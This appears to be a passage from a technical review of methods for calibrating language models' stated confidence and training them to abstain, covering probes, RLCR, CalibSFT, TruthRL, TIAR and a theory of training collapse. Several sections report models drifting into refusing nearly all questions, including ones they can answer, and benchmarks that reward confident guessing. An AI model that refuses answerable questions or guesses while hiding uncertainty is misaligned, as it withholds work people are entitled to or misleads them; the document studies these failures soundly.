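The predictor has few mistakes to learn from when the model is accurate. A thousand graded answers contain 400 mistakes if the model's accuracy is 60%, but only 20 if it is 98%. Hager and colleagues warn that a probe trained on easy questions may stay overconfident on hard ones. New hard questions are expensive, and Hager and colleagues put the cost of building GPQA, a graduate-level science test, at around $120,000. Hard questions can also become easy quickly. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

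Their workaround is to damage a copy of the model until it makes mistakes on easy questions. They either switch off random parts of its attention layers (dropout) or train it to do worse on those questions (unlearning). They then fit a probe to the copy's hidden states and apply it to the original model. On three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, these probes were notably better calibrated on hard questions than probes fitted to the undamaged model, and lost little on easy ones. The method relies on the damaged model's hidden states resembling those of an intact model on questions it can't answer.

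A predictor can also become outdated when the model is trained further. Zhang and colleagues, who compared trained abstention with score thresholds, found that training a model for accuracy often weakens the model's own confidence signals. A probe refitted to the new model largely kept its ability to pick out errors, so developers should plan to refit the probe after each round of accuracy training.

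### Turning a probe's score into a written number

Probes need access to hidden states, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, therefore used a probe as a teacher. They fitted it on 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA, using the hidden state of Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, after its reasoning and just before its answer. On TriviaQA, the model's own stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178, compared with 0.015 for the probe. On three other sets of factual questions, the stated confidence had an ECE between 0.44 and 0.66, while the probe's stayed below 0.08. On mathematics problems, the probe could still rank answers by how likely they were to be right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

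Next, the model answered each training question 20 times, and the researchers replaced every stated confidence with the probe's score. In one example, the model named York as the first British European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) with a confidence of 85. The probe gave 0.665, so the researchers changed the 85 to 66. They used another language model to filter out texts whose wording clashed with the new number, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the rest. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA. Its average ECE on the three other sets was 0.113, compared with 0.542 before.

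Xi and colleagues also tried using the share of right answers among the model's own samples as the teacher. This share estimated accuracy better than the first teacher did, but it produced a less calibrated model. Their explanation is that some of the variation in the share is not reflected in the hidden state, so the model being trained can only memorize it.

The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650, and choosing the highest-scoring answer was about as accurate as majority voting. This limitation matters less for referral, because the operator usually needs to decide whether to refer the question, not which of ten answers to keep.

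### RLCR's reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the answer and the report together. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a certain answer. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a penalty:

R = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the reported confidence. If the model reports 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

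The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is therefore (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and the expected reward is

E = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the report q is 2(p − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected reward is highest at q = p. For p = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for a report of 0.6 and 0.36 − 0.35² = 0.2375 for a report of 0.95.

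With the best report, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This incentive depends on giving correctness enough weight. Right and wrong answers both earn 0 when q = 0, so *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) tests a smaller weight on the penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects the reward to thresholds. Suppose an operator keeps an answer when q is at least t, and a kept answer scores 1 − t if right and −t if wrong. (Dividing both by 1 − t gives the scores in Chow's rule, +1 and −t/(1 − t).) Adding up the score over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives

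∫₀^q (z − t) dt = qz − q²/2

which is exactly half of RLCR's reward, because z² = z. RLCR therefore prepares a model for an operator whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Few operators are like that. If a model reports 0.99 when its true chance of being right is 0.90, RLCR's expected reward falls by only 0.0081. But an operator with a penalty of 19 for each mistake would set the threshold at 0.95 and accept the answer. The expected score would be 0.9 − 19 × 0.1 = −1, while abstaining would score 0. The reward therefore does little to correct errors in the high reports that a strict operator depends on most.

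### RLCR's results on the kinds of question used in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, once on factual questions and once on mathematics. The factual questions came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each of 20,000 questions, but removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. For mathematics, they used 15,000 problems with numerical answers. The model wrote 32 responses to each question, each containing reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. Training favoured the responses that received more reward than the average for that question.

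The comparison model learned from the correctness reward alone. The table includes two other signals for its answers: the average probability of the answer's tokens, and a classifier made by fine-tuning a second 7-billion-parameter model on graded answers. The last row adds a short supervised stage before RLCR, in which the model learned from 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model.

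| Signal | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Correctness reward, second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
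| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Supervised stage, then RLCR | – | – | – | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison model's ECE of 0.37 on HotpotQA equals its error rate, as it would if the model always reported 100% confidence. The evidence for RLCR's ranking of answers is weaker. On HotpotQA, the answer probability, which needs no extra training, ranked answers at least as well, and on mathematics the second model did clearly better than the version of RLCR without the supervised stage. RLCR's main advantage over the second model is that it needs only one model.

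RLCR's AUROC was 0.69 on the HotpotQA test questions, which came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, and 0.80 on held-out questions with paragraphs removed, as in training. The model had probably learned to report less confidence when evidence was missing, which doesn't help when all the evidence is there.

Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from the effect of having the model write out its doubts. Without this written analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the comparison model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward accounts for most of the gain.

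### RLCR's results on other kinds of question

Damani and colleagues then tested the models on datasets they had not used in training: six for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models. These are the averages:

| Signal | Trained on HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Trained on mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
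| Correctness reward, answer probability | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 52.5% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Correctness reward, second model | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Supervised stage, then RLCR | – | – | – | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Here RLCR ranked answers better than the second model, whose ranking had transferred poorly. A linear probe did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.53 in both cases. But that probe read the model's final layer, and Xi and colleagues found that probes near the output transfer less well than probes in the middle layers. A middle-layer probe might therefore have narrowed the gap.

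Some of the accuracy loss after the supervised stage was superficial. The model often found the right answer while reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line of instruction raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%.

An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and the results on individual tests show why. The HotpotQA-trained model got 12.1% of questions right on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, with an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA it got 91.3% right, with an ECE of 0.30. If it was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence rose only from about 0.46 on the first test to 0.61 on the second, while its accuracy rose by 79 percentage points.

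A model that reported its accuracy on each test as a constant confidence would have an average Brier score of 0.17 over the six tests, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. Setting those constants would require grading answers from each test first, but grading a small sample is often feasible and would correct much of the error in average confidence.

### Why reports stay in a narrow range

The proof shows which report earns the most reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that report. A model learns only from the reports it produces, and most models start by producing high ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from three recent open models and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

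The push that training gives towards or away from a report is provably proportional to how often the model produces that report. Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and the model chooses between reporting 0.95 and 0.6. If it reports 0.6 half the time, the push towards that report is about 0.031. If it reports 0.6 only 1% of the time, the push is about 0.0012, or 25 times smaller.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with RLCR. The ECE fell during training, but the model still reported its confidence using a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

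Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage that spreads out the model's reported confidences before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for a response is halfway between the share of right answers to that question and the response's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 40% of the answers are right, a right one gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2, so the targets still average 0.4 across all the answers. The model will learn to report 0.4 if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but may learn separate values if it can. The researchers then draw equal numbers of responses for every target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. On wrong responses, only the confidence counts towards the loss, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the mistake.

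The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other kinds.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: ECE | Other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
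| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination did best on calibration and ranking, and CalibSFT also improved both for the four other reinforcement learning methods in the study. Wang and colleagues claim that AUROC doesn't rise during RLCR training, which is hard to reconcile with their final results, where AUROC rises from 0.719 to 0.824. They have stronger evidence that the reported probabilities stay in a narrow range than that ranking doesn't improve.

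Other successors to RLCR change the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards for coverage at chosen levels of risk and for diversity. With these added rewards, removing RLCR's central term, the squared penalty, made little difference or even helped, so that term may not be essential once a reward compares answers across questions.

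### Calibrated reports that rank answers poorly

Even under a proper score, a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones scores best on average by reporting its overall accuracy every time, as Model A did in the earlier example.

Some of Damani and colleagues' runs came close to this. They repeated the HotpotQA training with two other open models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the Brier score a model would get if it reported its accuracy as its probability of being right on every question.

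| Model after RLCR | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.235 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.236 |

OLMo-2's ECE fell from 0.38 with the correctness reward to 0.09 with RLCR, but its Brier score was no better than if it had reported the same probability for every answer. Its AUROC was 0.58, too low for its probabilities to be a good basis for choosing which questions to refer. Qwen3-8B's Brier score was worse than a constant probability's. Both models ranked answers better on the unfamiliar tests, with average AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.71, so the weak results may be partly due to HotpotQA.

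Training can also improve calibration while making ranking worse, as CalibSFT alone did on the non-mathematical tests. An operator who looked only at ECE on those tests would have adopted a signal that was worse at choosing which answers to refer. Some researchers suspect that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

### When the grader is wrong

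All these methods train on the grader's marks, so what the model learns to report is the probability that the grader will accept its answer. Suppose the grader rejects a share m of right answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones. For an answer with a true probability p of being right, the best report is then

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

If an answer has probability p of being right, and the grader rejects a fraction m of right answers and accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, the probability that the grader accepts the answer is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f. A model trained on the grader's verdicts learns to report this probability instead of p. With p = 0.8, m = 0.10 and f = 0.05, it is 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73. If m and f are the same for all questions and add up to less than 1, answers that are more likely to be right still get higher reported probabilities, so only calibration suffers. But a grader's error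 rates usually differ between kinds of question. For example, a grader that compares text may accept all right dates but reject 30% of right film titles, because titles have several accepted forms. If this grader accepts no wrong answers, and the model gets 90% of titles and 70% of dates right, the model will learn to report 0.63 for titles and 0.70 for dates. An operator who refers answers below 0.65 will then refer the titles and keep the dates, even though the titles are more often right.

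Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact text matching. One of their examples asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. Exact matching counts that as wrong, so the response receives a reward of −0.16. With a confidence of 0.9, it would have received −0.81. Training on questions like this teaches a model to doubt answers that most readers would accept. For mathematics, they found that grading errors could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which software can check almost perfectly.

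Testing with the same grader hides the problem. The model that reports 0.73 for answers that are right 80% of the time will appear perfectly calibrated, because the grader accepts 73% of them. Xi and colleagues used one language model to grade answers for both fitting and testing their probe, so they checked 700 samples by hand and judged the grader reliable. An operator who plans to set a threshold on the probability a model has been trained to report needs to check the grader in a similar way on questions from actual use, and to measure its error rate separately for each kind of answer.

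## Rewards for declining to answer

RLCR makes the model answer every question and report its confidence. Other methods let the model decline, and reward "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. The best policy under such a reward is Chow's rule, but training does not always find it, and some models end up declining almost everything.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.01, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. If two models know the same facts, the one that guesses when unsure gets a higher score than the one that abstains.

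*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know", including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a test of repairing software. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a passable reply that contains invented facts. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than declining when the search finds nothing useful.

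Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t with each question and setting the penalty for mistakes according to t. If the penalty is unstated, models that often decline to answer do best under harsh penalties and models that rarely decline do best under mild ones, so no single model is best in general. If it is stated, one model can adapt and do well at every t. They also want these penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

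This is a proposal for tests, but several research groups have used the same kind of scoring as a training reward.

### TruthRL's reward of +1, 0 and −1

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, Chow's threshold is 0.5.

They train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The model writes a group of responses to each question. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training makes the response more or less likely.

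Suppose a group of eight has two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the advantage is 1.51 for a right answer, −0.90 for a wrong one and 0.30 for an abstention. Training then makes abstention more likely. With four right answers and two wrong ones, the advantage of abstaining would be −0.30. Abstaining has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which agrees with a threshold of 0.5. Wei and colleagues also tried a two-valued reward, which gives −1 to abstentions as well as wrong answers. Abstaining is then never better than guessing, and the model almost stopped abstaining.

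The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, the set of factual questions used in training, when the model also received retrieved documents. All values are percentages, and those in the first three columns are percentages of all questions. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
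| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 52.9 |
| R-Tuning-style labels | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 59.4 |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 60.4 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 74.5 |

Compared with the two-valued reward, TruthRL lowers the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. This is an improvement if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one. Applying a confidence threshold to the model trained with the two-valued reward might achieve something similar, and the next section covers that comparison.

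The improvement carried over to other questions. Averaged over CRAG and three question sets not used in training, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% with retrieved documents, and right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. Without documents, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, and right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0%. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, which are very different from CRAG, the TruthRL model answered 84.6% correctly and declined only 2.7%, while the model trained with R-Tuning-style labels declined 91.3%.

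Wei and colleagues also tried labelling questions in advance. They marked a question as unknown if the original model got it wrong in all 256 attempts, and then rewarded abstention on it with +1. This did slightly worse than the plain reward, and they suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

Their main measure, truthfulness, is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so a model that declines every question scores 0. On MuSiQue, a set of difficult questions that require several steps, every method scored lower than that in every setting. TruthRL came closest, with scores between −7.7 and −0.6.

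### TIAR's adjustment for difficulty

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining treats all questions as equally difficult. Their method computes the advantages as TruthRL does, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that were right. In the group with two right answers and four wrong ones, p̂ is one third, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.30 to 0.63. The other advantages stay the same. Pan and colleagues first tried changing the reward itself, but this also changed the group's average and weakened the push towards rare right answers on hard questions, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

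However, GRPO already compares an abstention with the other responses to the same question. The added term is positive when wrong answers outnumber right ones, but abstaining already had a positive advantage in those groups. TIAR therefore strengthens the existing incentive and leaves the threshold at 0.5.

The measured gains from TIAR are small. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 CRAG questions and tested on AbstentionBench, which includes many questions that a model should decline because they have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. They measured F1, which combines the share of those questions that the model declines with the share of its abstentions that are justified. TIAR scored higher than the plain reward on 17 of 31 datasets, which is about what would be expected by chance.

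According to the abstract, TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories. But in the paper's results for one dataset per category, it is the sole leader in one category with Llama 3.1 8B and in two with Qwen3-8B. Each result also comes from a single training run, and results seem to vary a lot between runs. On FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, accuracy was 54% without the adjustment, 37% at 0.3 of its full strength, 56% at half strength and 55% at full strength.

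### Varying the reward for abstaining

If abstaining earns r instead of 0, and right and wrong answers still earn +1 and −1, answering is better when u, the chance of being right, exceeds (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried r = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. As r increased, the share of CRAG questions their model declined rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. They conclude that r = 0 is best, but their truthfulness measure also counts an abstention as 0, which favours the model trained with r = 0. If the measure counted an abstention as half a right answer, the model trained with r = 0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 compared with 49.2.

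Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found much larger changes. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. These are the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the test questions:

| Reward for abstaining | Chow's threshold | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
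|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41 |

The models' starting accuracy may explain the difference. Without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8% right, so answering everything would earn it −0.06 on average, less than the 0.3 it would earn by always declining. Qwen got 67.5% right and would earn 0.35 by answering everything. But Granite could probably have done better than declining everything. In the run with a reward of 0 for declining, it still answered 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right, more than the 65% needed for answering to beat a reward of 0.3. This is weak evidence, because Granite answered only about 21 of the roughly 100 test questions.

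On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite initially abstained only 0.03% of the time, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the rate stayed at zero. Jha and colleagues then added a supervised stage that taught the model to abstain on questions it had got wrong. After that, reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining produced a model that abstained on 44.4% of problems, and a reward of 0 produced one that abstained on 96.1%. Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage had brought Granite to 66% correct answers, so the model that abstained on 96.1% was declining many problems that a model of its size could learn to solve.

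### How training can drift towards refusing everything

In August 2026, Che and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for this kind of collapse. They use the scoring behind Chow's rule, with a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. If an answer has chance u of being right, its expected score is m = (1 + λ)u − λ.

During training, the model answers with some probability a and abstains otherwise. It computes a from a number v, the logit of a, which can take any value. Training raises or lowers v in proportion to the slope of the expected reward. Most reinforcement learning of language models also subtracts a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the base model, the model before this training. The penalty acts as an anchor and should stop the model from drifting too far. With v₀ as the base model's logit, the combined slope is

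a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward and the anchor, which pulls the model back towards the base model. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times, so both the reward and the pull shrink as the model stops answering.

The anchor is also weak to begin with. Take λ = 4.5, u = 0.3, β = 0.001 and a base model that answers 88% of the time, so that v₀ = 2. Then m is −2.85. By the time the model answers only 0.1% of the time, v is −6.9 and the anchor's term is only +0.009. The reward's push towards abstaining is still about 300 times as strong as the anchor's push back.

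For a question with u = 0.3, refusing is the right result. The harm comes when the same push reaches questions the model can answer. Che and colleagues require three conditions for this:

- Answering everything loses score on average, so the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below Chow's threshold.
- The decisions on different questions depend on shared parameters and on a feature with a limited range. The model then can't lower its answer rate on hard questions without also lowering it on easy ones.
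- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training, instead of a decision that the operator makes afterwards.

Suppose 80% of the training questions have u = 0.25 and the other 20% have u = 0.95. With λ = 4.5, m is −3.125 for the hard questions and +0.725 for the easy ones. Weighted by their shares, the downward push is 2.5 and the upward push is 0.145, so a shared parameter moves towards refusal. Once the model rarely answers even the easy questions, the small factor a(1 − a) suppresses the reward that would bring those answers back. Che and colleagues prove that if each question had its own logit, training would lead to Chow's rule except in a narrow band around the threshold.

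A developer could easily miss the collapse because the average reward goes up. It starts below zero, because the model answers too many hard questions, and rises towards zero, which is what a model earns by declining everything. The model can eventually recover as it learns to tell easy questions from hard ones, but according to the theory, this may take far longer than a normal training run.

### How group normalization moves the threshold

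GRPO can cause a different error when answers are already rare, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel out the size of the penalty. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, and the penalty is 4.5. The average reward is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, but the advantage is still −2.65. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65.

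In this situation, training makes answering more likely whenever the chance of being right is above one half, whatever penalty the developer chose. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to give a threshold of 0.82, so the model should decline questions when its chance of being right is between 0.5 and 0.82. But GRPO pushes the model to answer these questions whenever answers become rare. When answers are more common, the penalty affects training again and pushes the model back towards abstaining. Che and colleagues show that the answer rate on these questions settles at a level that depends on the number of responses in a group. Skipping groups in which every response has the same reward, a common way to save computation, doesn't solve the problem.

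With a penalty of 1, the intended threshold is already one half, so normalization doesn't move it.

### The test on Qwen2.5

Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA and a threshold of 0.818. For 80% of the training questions, the model's measured accuracy was between 15% and 35%, and for the other 20% it was at least 90%. Each response had to start with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering. They used a version of reinforcement learning that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which rules out normalization as the cause.

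In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering on 500 easy questions held out from training fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. At the end of training, the slope of the reward was exactly 0 on a fixed set of questions, and the slope of the anchor was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

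In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the anchor on those questions. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout all three repeats. This is strong evidence that the penalties on hard questions made the model refuse the easy ones.

A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed, although that model already declined about half of the questions it could answer when given the option. Its median probability of answering had fallen by step 10, stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median ended at 1.0, but the average was 0.65 because the model still refused many easy questions. In the matching control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

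The set-up limits how far these results apply. Che and colleagues chose the mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points, and both models come from one family. The models chose between two symbols at the start of a response, so the experiments didn't test refusals in ordinary use, which can be worded in many ways and come at any point in the response. The proof also doesn't fully cover real language models, because it assumes that the decision to answer and the content of the answer depend on separate parameters.

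### Training a confidence report instead

The remedy that Che and colleagues propose is their design with a mandatory confidence report, which leaves the threshold to the operator. The reward for one answer is

R = αz + 1 − (q − z)²

where z (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and q (the reported confidence) are as in RLCR, and α is the weight on being right. With α = 1, this is RLCR's reward plus a constant. For any α, the slope with respect to the report is 2(u − q), as in RLCR. It doesn't contain the probability of answering, so the model can't switch off its own training signal by declining.

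The expected reward can also be written as

1 + (α − 1 + 2q)u − q²

The factor in front of u is what the model gains from a higher chance of being right. If α = 0, this factor is negative for any report below one half. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 would earn 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 would earn 1. Training could therefore make the model worse on hard questions.

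If α is exactly 1, the factor is 2q, which is zero when the report is zero. At this degenerate point, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so a model that is always wrong and always reports zero gets no gradient towards better answers. Any α above 1 makes the factor positive for every report. A model that starts out overconfident may never get near the degenerate point, which could be why Damani and colleagues trained successfully with α = 1.

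Che and colleagues used α = 2 on the same mixture of questions. A linear layer on the model's hidden state produced the confidence report, so they didn't test confidence the model states in words. With the 1.5B model, coverage on the easy questions at the threshold of 0.818 rose from 47% to 78–81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The accuracy figures must include harder questions, since the model could already answer more than 90% of the easy ones. In a single run, the 7B model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

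These results show that the model kept answering and became more accurate, but they are weaker evidence that its report separates right answers from wrong ones. If accuracy and the Brier score cover the same questions, always reporting 0.69 would give the 1.5B model a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than its actual 0.22. Always reporting 0.94 would give the 7B model a score of about 0.055, slightly worse than its actual 0.052. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the layer that produces the report is the main limitation at both sizes.

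### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues consider their theory consistent with the successes of TruthRL and TIAR. Both methods use a penalty of 1, so group normalization doesn't change their threshold. Che and colleagues also suggest that a model may not lower its score by answering every question in those methods' training sets, particularly when it has retrieved documents.

That second explanation fits only some of TruthRL's results. With documents, Llama 3.1 8B got 60.3% of the CRAG questions right under the two-valued reward, so answering everything would have earned a positive score. Without documents, it got only 42.8% right, so answering everything would have earned a negative score. Yet the model trained with TruthRL's reward answered 55% of the questions without documents, and was right on 70% of those. The training questions may have been easier than the test questions,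 or the model may have told hard questions from easy ones well enough to avoid collapsing into total refusal. Granite's total refusal in Jha and colleagues' experiments is closer to what the theory predicts. A developer who uses such a reward should therefore track the answer rate on questions the model is known to get right, as well as the average reward.

### How often frontier models abstain and err

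AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge published in November 2025, uses the same scoring as TruthRL. A model that declined every question would score 0. According to Che and colleagues, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above 0 in the first results, so nearly all the models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones, even though declining carried no penalty. For four of the models, they calculated between 0.73 and 1.17 right answers per wrong answer. With a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

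Pan and colleagues tested three leading models from late 2025 on AbstentionBench. The table shows the percentage of times each model declined when it should have, for four kinds of question.

| Reason to decline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known answer | 100 | 95.7 | 82.6 |
| Missing information in a maths problem | 62.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
| False premise | 55.6 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
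| Out-of-date information | 73.2 | 35.7 | 19.6 |

All three models usually recognized a question with no known answer, but they answered a third or more of the questions with a false premise. On the dataset about out-of-date information, Gemini 3 had the highest accuracy on questions with a reference answer (81.8%) and declined least often when it should have. The percentages suggest that each dataset contributed only a few dozen such questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Developers have since released newer models, whose rates may be quite different.

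## What a trained signal responds to

A lower error rate after abstention training doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at detecting its errors, because training may have improved its answers instead. The signal may also respond to something that usually accompanies errors, such as an unfamiliar topic. It would then miss errors on familiar topics and flag correct answers on unfamiliar ones.

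### Two ways to reach the same risk

Zhang and colleagues derive their formula for risk by counting errors. Training may correct some of the original model's wrong answers and spoil some of its right ones, and abstention removes the wrong answers that it withholds. The number of wrong answers that still reach users is therefore

wrong before − (corrected − spoiled) − wrong answers withheld

Dividing by the number of questions answered gives the earlier formula. At a given coverage, that formula gives a lower risk when A (the net gain from better answers) or D (the share of withheld answers that were wrong) is higher.

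In the example of 1,000 questions, the signal withheld 200 answers, 120 of them wrong, and left a risk of 10%. Suppose training halves this risk at the same coverage. One model could do this by withholding 160 wrong answers instead of 120, which raises D to 0.8. Another could correct 40 wrong answers and withhold the same 120, which gives A = 40/800 = 0.05 and leaves D at 0.6. Both models give 40 wrong answers, but only the first has become better at picking out errors.

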